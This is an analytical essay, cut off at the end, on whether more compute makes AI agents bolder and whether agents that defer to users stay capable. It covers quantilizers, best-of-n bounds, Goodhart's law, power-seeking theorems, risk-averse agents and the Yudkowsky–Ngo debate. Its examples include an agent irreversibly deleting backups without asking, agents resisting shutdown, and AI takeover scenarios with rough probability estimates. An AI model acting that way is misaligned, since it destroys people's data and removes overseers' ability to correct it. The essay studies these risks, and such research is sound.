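# Does greater AI capability require less cautious decision-making? Evidence on compute, aggressive policies and asking the user

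## The dispute and what would count as evidence

AI agents carry out tasks on a computer for a user, such as running commands, editing files and sending messages. Developers have to decide how much an agent may do before it checks with the user. One view in AI safety research is that the computing power developers use to make agents more capable also makes them bolder, and that bold agents will eventually make errors nobody can undo. The opposing view is that an agent can check with its user often and still be about as useful.

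Suppose an agent is asked to free disk space on a company server. It finds 30 gigabytes of caches and old logs, and an 800-gigabyte folder whose name suggests it holds last year's database backups. One version of the agent deletes the folder. This takes ninety seconds and leaves the disk half empty, but if the folder held the only copy of the customer records, the company has lost them. Another version clears only the caches and logs, asks the administrator whether another copy of the folder exists, and waits for an answer, perhaps for a few hours.

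Both versions may run on the same underlying model, but they differ in their *policy*, the rule that determines which action a system takes in each situation. Asking a question counts as an action. The deleting agent has an *aggressive policy*, which takes the highest-scoring action it can find and seldom stops to ask, even when the action is unusual or irreversible. The other has a *cautious policy*, which keeps to familiar actions or asks when it is uncertain or the stakes are high. *Deferral* means handing a decision to a person, and an agent's *query rate* is the share of decisions on which it asks. The number of free gigabytes is a *proxy objective*, a measurable score that only partly matches what the company wants, because the company also wants to keep its records.

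A *catastrophe* is an error that nobody can repair afterwards. The term ranges from a deleted database to a loss of human control over AI systems, and evidence about databases is at best indirect evidence about control. *Capability* means how well and how widely a system completes tasks, including its results, its speed and the length of task it can finish. The deleting agent scores higher on a test that measures only gigabytes and seconds, but it may not if the test also checks for the customer records.

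*Compute* comes in two kinds. Training compute is the number of operations a developer uses to build a model. Inference compute is the number used to run the finished model, which increases with longer reasoning, more attempts or more agents on the same job.

### Two claims

The dispute comes down to two claims that someone could test.

- **Claim A:** more compute spent on capability predictably yields more aggressive policies, and more catastrophic failures with them.
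- **Claim B:** a system that often asks its user can keep comparable capability.

A and B are logically independent. Both are true if training against a score pushes agents toward boldness and a developer could also train them to ask users with little loss of speed. The outcome then depends on whether developers accept that loss when their rivals don't, which is a question for models of races between developers. Both are false if extra compute mostly teaches agents what users mind, so that damage becomes rarer, but frequent questions still ruin the product because people are slow to answer. The bad case is A without B, where capable systems become bolder and the remedy slows them too much for anyone to use it.

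The answers may also depend on how capable the agent is. An agent that spends ten minutes on a spreadsheet can ask two questions and lose almost nothing, but one that runs a week-long engineering project may face choices its user cannot judge, in which case asking gains little. Claim A could hold for weak agents, which don't understand what a backup is for, and fail for better ones. It could also appear false for years and become true once agents find actions that nobody thought to forbid.

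A proper test of claim A would vary compute while holding the training objective, the instructions and the agent's permissions fixed, and count how often the agent does something irreversible without asking. Permissions need to be fixed because companies give better agents more access, and an agent with the same policy and wider access will do more damage. The claim is also ambiguous between the rate of harm and the total. If a new model ruins half as many jobs per thousand as the old one but people give it ten times as many jobs, it ruins five times as many in total, even though its policy is safer. The rate is better evidence about policies, but the total matters for risk.

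The natural test of claim B is to take one model and vary only how readily it asks the user. A useful study records which decisions the model asked about as well as how often it asked, because an agent that asks about 5% of its deletions is no safer if the backup folder is among the 95% it deletes without asking.

"Comparable capability" is hard to define precisely. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability is an interval scale, one on which each unit always stands for the same amount of improvement, as one degree Celsius does for heat. If he is right, saying that caution lowers an agent's score by three points on some index has no fixed meaning. It is simpler to give two versions of an agent the same set of jobs and compare how many each finished, how long it took and what it broke. For claim A, changing the scale can alter the steepness of a trend but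 not its direction, so claims that aggression grows "faster than capability" deserve some suspicion.

No single kind of evidence covers both claims. A theorem can show that a safe and capable agent is possible under stated assumptions, but it can't show whether ordinary training would produce one. Experiments can isolate the effect of compute, but the catastrophes they measure occur only in sandboxes. Deployed agents do real damage, but it is hard to separate the effects of the model, its permissions and careless users.

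### Act-based agents and the case for asking

Much of the argument for claim B comes from essays by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. In Arbital's *Approval directed agents* he describes a human, Hugh, and an agent, Arthur. A conventional goal-directed agent estimates the outcome of each action and picks the one that best serves its goal. Arthur instead picks the action $a$ with the highest expected rating $E[r(a)]$, where $r(a)$ is the rating Hugh would give the action itself if he considered it at length.

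In most cases Arthur predicts Hugh's rating instead of asking for it, and Christiano hopes this will avoid the need for a person to approve every step. An approval-directed agent can therefore act on its user's judgment while rarely querying the user. As a precaution, Christiano adds that when stakes are high, Hugh should sometimes make Arthur consult the real Hugh, even if Arthur already knows the answer. Otherwise Arthur would ask only when he was unsure, and the dangerous cases include those where he is confident and wrong.

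How boldly Arthur acts depends heavily on how Hugh rates actions. In Christiano's example, Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes that Hugh knows for certain whether it will hold. If Hugh gives 1 to whichever action is in fact best and 0 to everything else, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and stopping has 0.01, so Arthur drives. Suppose Hugh instead gives a needless stop the rating $x$ and keeps the other ratings the same. Stopping then has an expected rating of $0.99x + 0.01$, which exceeds 0.99 only if $x$ is above roughly 0.99. Hugh therefore has to treat excess caution as a very small fault before Arthur will stop. Arthur's intelligence and his beliefs about the bridge are identical in the two cases, so at least in this toy model, the agent's aggressiveness comes from the scoring rule rather than from compute.

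Approval-directed agents belong to a wider family that Christiano calls *act-based agents*, which work from the user's short-term preferences: what the user would approve of, would do, or would find useful for the job at hand. In Arbital's *Act based agents* he gives the argument that later writers quote most. He argues that an agent needs only the vaguest understanding of people to guess that its user would object to being killed. An agent whose initial interpretation of what humans want is anywhere near the right one will already "ask the user what to do, and don't manipulate them", and the user's answers will then lead it to the right interpretation. Designers therefore only have to get the agent to start somewhere within a large range of good-enough behaviours.

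The server case fits this fairly well. The agent needs to know only that people dislike losing files they cannot get back, which any current model knows. It can do without knowing which folders matter to the company. But the argument assumes that the agent acts on its model of the user. An agent might correctly predict that the administrator would be horrified and delete the folder anyway, because its training rewarded freeing disk space. No one has measured the crater, either. Christiano's own example, killing the user, is about as easy a case as one could pick, and most real decisions lie closer to the edge of the crater.

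Christiano acknowledges that the approach limits how good an agent's decisions can be. Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both Arthur and Hugh, so his decisions cannot be better than those of the weaker of the two. Act-based agents have only as much foresight as their users, who need to be roughly their intellectual peers. Christiano thinks this is less demanding than it sounds, because users can get help from other AI systems and people they trust, and it seems fine to him if a person needs a few days to evaluate a decision that an AI makes in seconds. One of his three biggest worries is whether an approval-directed agent is generally as useful as a goal-directed one, which is very nearly claim B. He called himself "cautiously optimistic".

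A critic in a forum discussion of act-based agents wrote that these agents would have to compete with fully autonomous ones, and that dependence on humans would probably leave them weaker in at least one decisive area, such as speed, creativity, warfare or self-improvement. They might therefore be safe but still lose. Christiano answered that he saw no reason why an approval-directed agent should be at a serious disadvantage to one trained by reinforcement learning (training that makes well-scoring behaviour more frequent), though he conceded the point for agents that merely imitate humans. He thought human oversight was workable as long as developers could tolerate an overhead of under 1%. Neither side had measurements, but the 1% figure is useful because it gives "comparable capability" a threshold that a study could find unmet.

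The case for asking reached funders through Dewey (2017), in *My current thoughts on MIRI's “highly reliable agent design” work*. Daniel Dewey led technical AI safety research at the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker, and was assessing the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wanted a complete formal theory of reasoning before anyone built advanced AI. Dewey thought it more promising to train systems to reason in ways people approve of, and to make them conservative. He wanted a system to "check in" with humans and act more carefully in any of four situations:

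- it is in an unfamiliar domain;
- it has low confidence that people would approve of its reasoning or its decision;
- it has low confidence in its prediction of the consequences;
- the action could cause significant harm.

The first three conditions depend on the agent noticing its own ignorance, so they won't stop an agent that is sure the backup folder is junk. The fourth applies however sure the agent is. It does require the agent to recognise that deleting 800 gigabytes could hurt someone, but that seems easier to learn than noticing what it doesn't know.

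Dewey judged that learning this kind of behaviour was not many orders of magnitude harder than what AI systems already did well, and he quoted Christiano's crater passage in support. He was about 75% confident that such research looked better than MIRI's. He did not go higher partly because learned rules of reasoning might work much less well for systems far more powerful than people, and because hardly anyone had worked on the question. In a comment on the post, Wei Dai worried that Christiano's approach looked better only because it had received less criticism, since MIRI's had been discussed online at least ten times as much. Christiano accepted the basic point but thought his proposals were easier to criticise usefully because he was already writing them down as code. Dai's comment seems a fair objection to Dewey's 2017 estimate of 75%.

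### Three routes from compute to behaviour

Compute might change how aggressively a system behaves in at least three ways, and they do not all push in the same direction.

**Stronger search** is the main mechanism behind claim A. An agent with more compute can consider more actions and predict their scores more accurately. On the server, a weak agent finds the caches, while a stronger one might notice that switching off the snapshot service, which keeps old versions of every file, frees two terabytes. If the score is a proxy, the highest-scoring action on a longer list is more likely to score well for the wrong reason.

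More capable models also predict people better. Christiano argues that even a fairly weak reasoner can learn that Hugh tends to disapprove of actions that take control away from him. An agent with this knowledge breaks fewer things people care about and has less need to ask. A falling query rate may therefore mean that the agent has become reckless or that it knows the answers. Only the errors it makes on decisions it did not ask about can show which.

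The faster an agent is relative to the human, the less often it can ask questions without greatly delaying the job. If an agent takes time $t$ over each decision, a person takes time $h$ to answer, and the agent waits for every answer, then asking about a fraction $q$ of decisions lengthens the job by a fraction $qh/t$. With three-second decisions and five-minute answers, $h/t$ is 100, so an overhead of 1% allows one question in ten thousand decisions. If the agent becomes ten times faster, that falls to one in a hundred thousand, even though the agent is no bolder. It could reduce the delay by working on something else while it waits. Some decisions leave no time to ask at all. *Agency in humans and AI* (2026) gives the example of driverless vehicles, which must make split-second decisions to avoid accidents and cannot consult a human controller. A car can still brake in that situation,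 so speed can rule out deferral and still allow other kinds of caution.

### How much of capability is compute

Claim A is about compute, but the compute used to train a model is a worse guide to its capability than it once seemed. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that algorithmic progress, meaning better methods rather than more operations, has been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. Jared Kaplan is chief science officer of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train, and public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high.

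Kaplan was answering a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that developers pace their work using shared limits based on *pretraining loss*. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text, before reinforcement learning trains it to write code, solve science problems and act as an assistant. The figures from Kaplan's post, which Faisal (2026) cites in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, show that loss and capability are only loosely connected. The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of an index that combines many capability tests.

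| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models predict text almost equally well, but their capability scores are 22 points apart. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than any of them and still scores below o1 and o3. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) notes that the evaluation set-ups behind the scores differed, though a gap of 22 points seems too large to come from that alone. Kaplan attributes the capability gains without better text prediction to large-scale reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* is consistent with this explanation. The best score on the research group's own index grew almost twice as fast from April 2024 as in the two years before, and the change came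 roughly when reasoning models arrived and developers turned to reinforcement learning.

Compute is still important. Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and better methods depend on it. Researchers need compute to find out which of their ideas work. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models software progress as proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45, so doubling the compute alone speeds progress up by about 37%. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many methods also bring large gains only in large training runs. His hypothetical example is a technique that saves 10% at $10^{20}$ operations and makes a run four times as efficient at $10^{25}$.

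Data also matters. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on each year's public recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025. They found that better data improved efficiency 12-fold, while better models improved it 3.7-fold. Their largest runs used $10^{19}$ operations, a ten-millionth of $10^{26}$, so the split could be quite different at the frontier.

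For claim A, what developers use compute for probably matters more than how much they use. Pretraining mostly adds knowledge, including knowledge of what people object to. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent, so a model will keep asking the user only if the score rewards questions or at least doesn't penalise them. Christiano raised a version of this problem early. He wrote that selecting for approval-directed behaviour would be difficult if developers searched over agents as black boxes and kept the best performers, though he thought such a search unlikely. Present-day reinforcement learning is closer to this than he expected, although it starts from a model that already knows a great deal about people. Kaplan has a related worry about Pachocki's limits, which is that a cap on pretraining alone could push developers toward smaller pretrained models with heavier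 and possibly less safe reinforcement learning.

Inference compute is easier to study because a researcher can keep a finished model's training and instructions fixed and let it reason for longer or make a hundred attempts instead of one. More attempts strengthen the search for a high score. Longer reasoning could make the agent more or less cautious, since the agent on the server might use the extra time to find the snapshot service or to consider whether anyone has a second copy of the backups.

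## Mathematical arguments that stronger optimisation makes policies more extreme

The simplest way to use inference compute is to make a hundred attempts and keep the best. A proposal for a deliberately restrained agent includes an exact calculation of how this affects rare actions.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed an agent with an adjustable amount of optimisation, which she called a *quantilizer*. In MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the agent starts from a base distribution, which assigns each available action a probability, such as the probability that a person would take it. The agent ranks the actions by estimated value, keeps the top fraction $q$ of the probability and picks at random from that fraction. At $q = 1$ it imitates the base distribution, and as $q$ shrinks towards zero it becomes a maximiser.

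For the agent clearing disk space, the base distribution could be the actions experienced administrators take when a disk fills up. A 0.01-quantilizer would then choose at random from the 1% of those actions that free the most space.

The safety guarantee is short enough to derive here. Write $D(a)$ for the base probability of an action and $Q(a)$ for the quantilizer's. The agent discards all but a fraction $q$ of the probability and scales up the remainder by $1/q$, so no action can become more than $1/q$ times as likely as before:

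$$Q(a) \le \frac{D(a)}{q}$$

Let $c(a) \ge 0$ be the cost of an action, which the agent does not need to know. Multiplying both sides by $c(a)$ and adding up over all actions gives

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a)$$

The quantilizer's expected cost is at most $1/q$ times the base cost. If $c$ is 1 for a catastrophe and 0 for everything else, both expected costs are the chances of a catastrophe. If administrators destroy the only copy of something in one decision out of a million, the quantilizer's chance of doing so is at most 1 in 10,000 at $q = 0.01$ and at most 1 in 10 at $q = 0.00001$. At $q = 0.000001$ the bound reaches 1 and no longer limits the risk. Taylor also proved that no other rule with the same bound on cost achieves a higher estimated value.

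The agent reaches the ceiling only if all the catastrophic actions are in the top fraction. If they score badly, the quantilizer discards them and becomes safer than the people it imitates. In the disk example, the actual risk is probably close to the ceiling, because deleting a huge folder of backups frees more space than any harmless action. Whether harmful actions score this highly depends on the job and can't be worked out by algebra.

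Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows when quantilization's guarantee fails. He splits an action's true value into the score the agent sees and a hidden part it doesn't. The guarantee holds only if the hidden part has an upper limit, so that no action is far better than it looks. Without that limit, a huge hidden benefit in one action can mask a huge hidden harm in another, so you can infer very little from the base distribution's good average. Plain imitation is then the only rule with any guarantee. Carey also shows that any rule that sometimes takes actions outside the base distribution can do unboundedly badly. This is a problem for an agent whose extra compute lets it find tricks no administrator has tried.

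He ran small experiments in three simulated games, giving agents a misleading score, such as how far a hopping robot leans forward when the real aim was for it to travel. A reinforcement learner exploited the score in every game, and quantilizers trained on the best-scoring human play did better. A 0.01-quantilizer also clearly beat plain imitation in the hopping game, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including the only game where the guarantee applied.

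Taylor found that quantilizers also behave poorly in repeated games, and their risk can accumulate over long jobs. If each decision carries its own separate risk of at most 1 in 10,000, the risk over a thousand decisions could add up to 1 in 10. The problem is worse if a catastrophe takes three steps in a row, none of them harmful alone. The factors then multiply, so at $q = 0.01$ the sequence can become $100^3$, or a million, times as likely. If an agent quantilizes over whole plans, the factor of 100 applies only once, but the agent has to generate and rank whole plans.

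### The best of n attempts

*Best-of-n sampling* is much more common in practice. A model makes $n$ attempts, a scoring model ranks them and the top one becomes the answer. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact probability of each outcome. Let $F(y)$ be the chance that a single attempt scores no higher than answer $y$, and $F^-(y)$ the chance that it scores strictly lower. If no two answers tie, $y$ wins when all $n$ attempts score at most as high as $y$ and at least one of them is $y$ itself:

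$$\pi^{(n)}(y) = F(y)^n - F^-(y)^n$$

The difference $F(y) - F^-(y)$ is just $\pi(y)$, the chance that one attempt produces $y$. For any two numbers $a \ge b$ between 0 and 1, $a^n - b^n$ is at most $n(a-b)$, so

$$\pi^{(n)}(y) \le n\,\pi(y)$$

This is the quantilizer's bound with $n$ in place of $1/q$. The divergence bounds in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) give the same factor as a limiting case. The factor is also intuitive, because an answer can be selected only if one of the $n$ attempts produces it.

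A hundred attempts therefore use about a hundred times as much inference compute as one, and they raise the upper bound on the chance of catastrophe by the same factor. The table again uses a base chance of one in a million. Its last column gives the actual chance in the worst case, where the catastrophic action outscores every other action.

| Attempts $n$ | Matching $q$ | Ceiling on catastrophe | Actual chance if the catastrophe scores highest |
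|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.00001 | 1 in 10 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | no guarantee | 63% |

Outside the worst case, more attempts can make an agent safer. If a bad action outscores 99% of attempts, picking the highest-scoring of 100 attempts makes that action about 37 times as likely as it is in a single attempt. Picking from 1,000 makes it about 23 times less likely than in a single attempt, because another attempt nearly always scores higher. Strong search mostly selects actions from the very top of the ranking, so the risk depends on whether those actions are bad.

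Stopping early can lose a developer a lot of capability on hard tasks. Beirami and colleagues prove that the best of $n$ attempts beats a single fresh one at most $n/(n+1)$ of the time, judged by the same score. This limit rises only slightly, from 99.0% for 100 attempts to 99.9% for 1,000. But on a task where only one attempt in a thousand works, the chance of at least one success rises from less than 10% with 100 attempts to 63% with 1,000. Rare disasters become more likely with more attempts for the same reason.

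The essay *Quantilizers and Generative Models* concludes from this that a quantilizer becomes more powerful than the model it samples from only by becoming more dangerous, and that it uses a lot of compute for a small amount of optimisation. One commenter replied that quantilizers should instead be compared with agents that maximise, because they only need to be safer than those agents.

I think a better reply is that developers can change the base distribution. If training raises the success rate from one in a thousand to one in two, the agent can finish the job in a couple of attempts, with at most about twice the base risk. Compute used in training then raises capability without strong search at run time. But the guarantee depends on the risk of the new base distribution, which someone would have to measure, because the one-in-a-million figure came from human administrators.

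### Why a proxy fails under strong search

The bounds hold for any ranking, and they don't explain why catastrophes would rank near the top. The usual explanation is *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes several mechanisms behind the law, following a classification by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant. Two of these mechanisms matter most here.

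*Regressional* Goodhart occurs whenever the proxy and the goal are imperfectly correlated. Basketball players chosen by height alone tend to be worse than their height suggests. If goal and error are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, an action that scores 6 points above average is, on average, only 3 points better. This is fairly harmless, because a higher score still means a better action on average and the agent can correct for the inflation.

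*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes the agent out of the range where the correlation held. Among ordinary clean-ups, more free space usually means a better job. But the actions that free the most space are ones that ordinary clean-ups never include, such as wiping the backups. This failure is harder to anticipate because the agent's behaviour may look fine until the search is strong enough to leave the normal range.

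*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) analyses how much damage to expect from optimising an imperfect measure of a goal. It models the measure as $M = G + \xi$, where $G$ is the true goal and $\xi$ is an independent error. Among the options with the highest $M$, the correlation between $M$ and $G$ depends on the tail of the error, meaning how often very large errors occur.

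- With a goal limited to a fixed range and exponentially distributed errors, the goal improves for a while and then stops improving. Further optimisation is useless but does no harm, which they call a weak Goodhart's law.
- With normally distributed goals and errors, the correlation fades extremely slowly.
- With power-law errors whose tail is thicker than the goal's, the correlation among the top options can turn negative, so pushing the measure higher makes things worse. They call this the strong version.

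The amount of optimisation that is safe depends heavily on how thick the error's tail is. For thick-tailed errors, they suggest that an overall correlation of 0.99 between measure and goal makes it unwise to select more narrowly than the top 14% of options. Choosing the top 1% safely would require a correlation of about 0.99995. With normal errors and a correlation of 0.99, their formula puts the danger point at roughly the best option in 50 billion. They also construct a case where the errors are most extreme for the worst outcomes. In that case, the expected value of the goal falls without limit as optimisation increases. A developer who knows only that a test correlates well with real usefulness can't tell which of these cases applies. The tail of the error must be measured, which is hard because it concerns rare actions.

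### Compute can also improve the judging

A more intelligent selection rule avoids some of this. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyse a scoring model whose typical error on ordinary answers is $\varepsilon$. Constants and logarithms aside, they show that best-of-$N$ falls short of a good reference policy by at most

$$\frac{C}{N} + \varepsilon\sqrt{N}$$

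$C$ measures how rare the reference policy's answers are for the model. The first term shrinks with more attempts, because a good answer is more likely to turn up. The second grows, because the scoring model is more likely to badly misjudge a strange answer. With $C = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, both terms are 0.01 at a hundred attempts, so the total is 0.02. At ten thousand attempts the total is about 0.1. Huang and colleagues also prove that in some cases the loss does grow as the second term describes.

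The paper then gives a rule whose guarantee doesn't get worse with more attempts. The rule favours high-scoring answers but limits how much extra probability a high score can earn, so a strange answer with a very high score can't dominate the choice. Its loss is guaranteed to be at most about $\varepsilon\sqrt{C}$. In the example that is 0.001, about a twentieth of the best that plain best-of-$N$ can guarantee, but reaching it takes roughly a thousand attempts instead of one or two hundred. Here the more cautious policy uses more compute, the opposite of what one would expect from claim A.

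Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, similarly subtract a penalty for unfamiliarity from each answer's score. With 512 attempts at school mathematics problems, this raised a small model's accuracy from 71.5% to 81.1%. Neither rule involves asking anyone, so they support only the narrower point that staying near familiar answers need not reduce capability.

This kind of caution stops giving a useful guarantee when $C$ is too large. If the model produces the only good answer once in a million attempts, $C$ is a million and the guarantee in the example allows a loss of $0.001 \times 1{,}000 = 1$, the whole range of the score. The rule therefore guarantees nothing on jobs that need a very unusual answer. Huang and colleagues prove that no other selection rule could do much better in the worst case, so the remaining option is to reduce $\varepsilon$.

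Developers can also spend compute on reducing scoring errors, by training a larger scoring model, having it reason for longer, or running the agent's plan in a test environment first. Under plain best-of-$N$, a hundredfold increase in attempts leaves the second term unchanged if the scoring error falls tenfold. Claim A depends partly on whether extra compute reduces scoring errors at that rate, and whether it does so for rare actions as well as common ones. This has to be measured, because the theory only gives the rate required.

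### Objectives that leave things out

A score can go wrong through random error, but it can also omit something people care about, as a count of free gigabytes omits the customer records. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with $L$ features that people value and an agent whose objective includes fewer than $L$ of them. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one feature means less of another.

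The paper's example is a system that ranks posts for a website. The designer values advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being, and the total value is the sum of the four. Because attention is limited, the sum of the four squares cannot exceed 100. The system's objective includes only revenue and engagement, because the other two are too hard to measure. Suppose, for illustration, that revenue and engagement start at 1 each and the other two at 7 each, for a total of 16. As the system shifts attention towards revenue and engagement, the total rises to 20, when all four stand at 5, then falls to about 14 when diversity and well-being reach zero. The system's own score rises throughout, from 2 to about 14, so it would not show when the total starts to fall.

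The paper's main theorem gives the exact conditions under which optimising any fixed, incomplete objective eventually leaves people arbitrarily badly off, whatever algorithm the agent uses. Loosely, a large enough change in any direction must make the world either impossible or undesirable, and at least one feature omitted from the objective must be able to fall far enough. In this model, more compute takes the agent further along the same path without otherwise changing the agent, and a weak optimiser left running for long enough would end up in the same place.

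That result assumes a fixed objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also let the person replace the objective at regular intervals, choosing each time the features that matter most in the current state of the world. In the worst case this doesn't help, because the agent could wreck an omitted feature for a trivial gain, and the person's best option is to switch the agent off immediately. But if the agent doesn't waste resources like this and moves slowly enough between updates, every step improves the person's situation until the most important features matter about equally. If the agent can also avoid disturbing the features its current objective omits, the process reaches the best possible state.

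This result comes closer than any other in the section to proving claim B. It strictly requires that the agent's speed multiplied by the time between updates stay within the region where the current objective is a good guide. An agent ten times as fast needs updates ten times as often, so slow human answers delay it here too. The result also assumes that the agent leaves the person free to change the objective. The off-switch game, which models when a machine will let someone turn it off, addresses this assumption directly.

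### Power-seeking theorems

An agent with a bad objective does more damage if it also resists correction. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner et al., 2021) proves that, in many environments, most objectives make it optimal to keep more options open. In a toy example, an agent can accept shutdown, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and reach any of 99 others. If the 100 outcomes are scored at random, shutdown has the highest score one time in a hundred, so the best policy avoids it for 99% of objectives. The theorem generalises this to environments where one choice gives access to everything another does, up to relabelling, and more.

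The proof is sound but easy to overinterpret. It counts objectives as if they were chosen at random, whereas developers choose training data and rewards deliberately, and the resulting objectives could be concentrated in the 1%. It also concerns optimal policies, which no trained network has. A 2022 follow-up by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extends the result to many suboptimal decision rules, provided they can be redirected to different targets easily enough, but it doesn't establish which targets training produces. Compute doesn't appear in the original theorem, which treats the search for the best policy as already complete.

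A policy that keeps its options open can still be cautious. Deleting the only backup closes off options, so such a policy has some reason to leave it alone and even to ask about it. The worry is about a narrower set of actions, such as evading shutdown or collecting money and access. How much those actions help depends on the task. An agent that has ten minutes to tidy a spreadsheet gains nothing from acquiring a second server first, but one with a two-year research project might. Capability here includes handling longer tasks, so greater capability can lead to power-seeking without any change in the agent's objective.

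### Agents that avoid gambles

Seizing resources is usually a gamble, and whether the gamble is worth taking depends on the agent's attitude to risk. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AI systems so that each extra unit of resources matters less to them than the last. Its preferred form gives an agent with wealth $w$ the utility

$$u(w) = 1 - e^{-\alpha w}$$

where a larger $\alpha$ means more aversion to risk. With $\alpha = 0.01$ and wealth in dollars, the agent prefers a certain $40 to an even chance of $100 or nothing.

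Suppose the agent has an even chance of taking over the world and gets nothing if it fails. Suppose it also thinks there is a 51% chance that people would honour an offer to pay it for cooperating. A payment of $x$ dollars is enough if $0.51(1 - e^{-0.01x})$ exceeds 0.5, which it does at about $394. Spread over time at a 10% discount rate, that is about ten cents a day. An agent that valued resources in proportion to their amount would want more than half the universe. Even at $\alpha = 0.000001$, where the agent is nearly indifferent to risk in thousand-dollar bets, the payment is about $3.9 million.

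This matters for claim A because the agent can be an excellent optimiser, and better search only makes it better at finding the safe option. The proposal does require the agent to consider payment more likely than a successful takeover, and Forethought accepts that an extremely powerful system might be too confident of winning for any offer to work. Too much risk aversion is also a problem. At $\alpha = 0.01$ the agent turns down a 99% chance of stealing $10 for a 51% chance of $394, but at $\alpha = 1$ it would steal.

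The proposal also makes the agent averse only to losing its own resources. An agent could be very careful with those and still delete the company's backups if it thought the job required it. It is also an empirical question whether training can give a model attitudes to risk that remain stable when the stakes are far larger than any in training.

### Yudkowsky and Ngo on powerful work

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, makes a more general argument that no such adjustment will be enough. He thinks the danger comes from the work itself, because sufficiently powerful work requires a search that is dangerous wherever it happens. He debated this in 2021 with Richard Ngo, an AI researcher then at OpenAI. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, summarised the case Yudkowsky made to Ngo, and Yudkowsky corrected parts of the summary. It runs roughly like this:

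1. Developers will keep improving AI until some system can do work that transforms the world. Then either the world ends or someone uses such a system to stop careless developers from ending it.
2. Work of that kind needs plans that come from forecasting consequences, spotting obstacles and searching for ways around them. A long list of shallow rules of thumb won't get there.
3. Developers select systems for impressive results, so they will eventually get systems that search in this general way. Selecting for results does not determine what the systems are searching *for*.
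4. Most goals give an agent reason to survive and gain power, to an extent that would lead to human extinction.
5. None of the known proposals for avoiding this works, so catastrophe is the default.

Ngo thought a system could plan very well and still defer to the user. It might judge plans partly by whether they defer, not only by their outcomes in the world. Developers could also build systems that only describe plans for people to carry out, or limit how a system reasons. Yudkowsky replied that describing a plan is hardly safer than executing it if the plan is powerful and nobody can check it. He accepted that deferential planners are possible, but he expected such constraints to weaken the planning and did not expect the first very capable systems to have them.

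The disagreement is therefore largely about claim B, and depends on how much is lost by deferring. The quantilizer bound makes part of Yudkowsky's case precise. If people would produce a world-changing plan once in a billion tries, an agent that produces it reliably has to make it nearly a billion times as likely. If the base risk of catastrophe is one in a million, the bound then guarantees nothing. A catastrophe is possible under the bound, but Yudkowsky needs the third and fourth premises to show that it is probable.

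Those premises are mostly empirical. The second is about how much search difficult work takes, and the third is about what training selects for. The power-seeking theorems support the fourth only if the goals training produces resemble a random draw. Shah doubted the argument on several of these points. He thought a system's goals were reasonably likely to turn out good enough without much effort. He also thought that having people carry out the plans would raise the level of intelligence at which the danger starts, because a dangerous plan would have to be too complicated for them to see where it led.

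Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* distinguishes three sources of risk that are easy to confuse. More capable systems may be more likely to work against their developers, in part because developers will rely more on reinforcement learning over long tasks. People will also give these systems more work and more access, and the systems will be better at causing harm if they try. Only the first is a change in the systems' policy, so only the first bears on claim A as a claim about aggression.

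The post roughly estimates the total risk for a company that makes no special effort against hidden misalignment. The risk is about as bad as a 0.25% chance of AI takeover for AI that triples the pace of AI research, 5% for AI that speeds it up tenfold, and 25% for AI that can just about automate it completely. These are one researcher's guesses, and the post describes them as very uncertain.

Shah and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how suddenly rules of thumb would give way to real planning. Shah expected the rules to become gradually less shallow until they amounted to planning, and he suspected that Yudkowsky expected a sharper break. Experiments on existing agents should already detect part of a gradual trend, but if there is a sharp break, reassuring results from agents that haven't reached it would be much weaker evidence.

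## Mathematical models of when to defer

Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed about how much an agent loses by deferring. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, worked this out for a single decision. An agent is considering one action, which is worth $U$ to a person. The person knows $U$, but the agent only has a probability distribution over it. The agent wants whatever is best for the person, and it has three options:

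- act straight away, which is worth $E[U]$ on average;
- switch itself off, or simply do nothing, which is worth 0;
- propose the action and wait while the person either allows it or switches the agent off.

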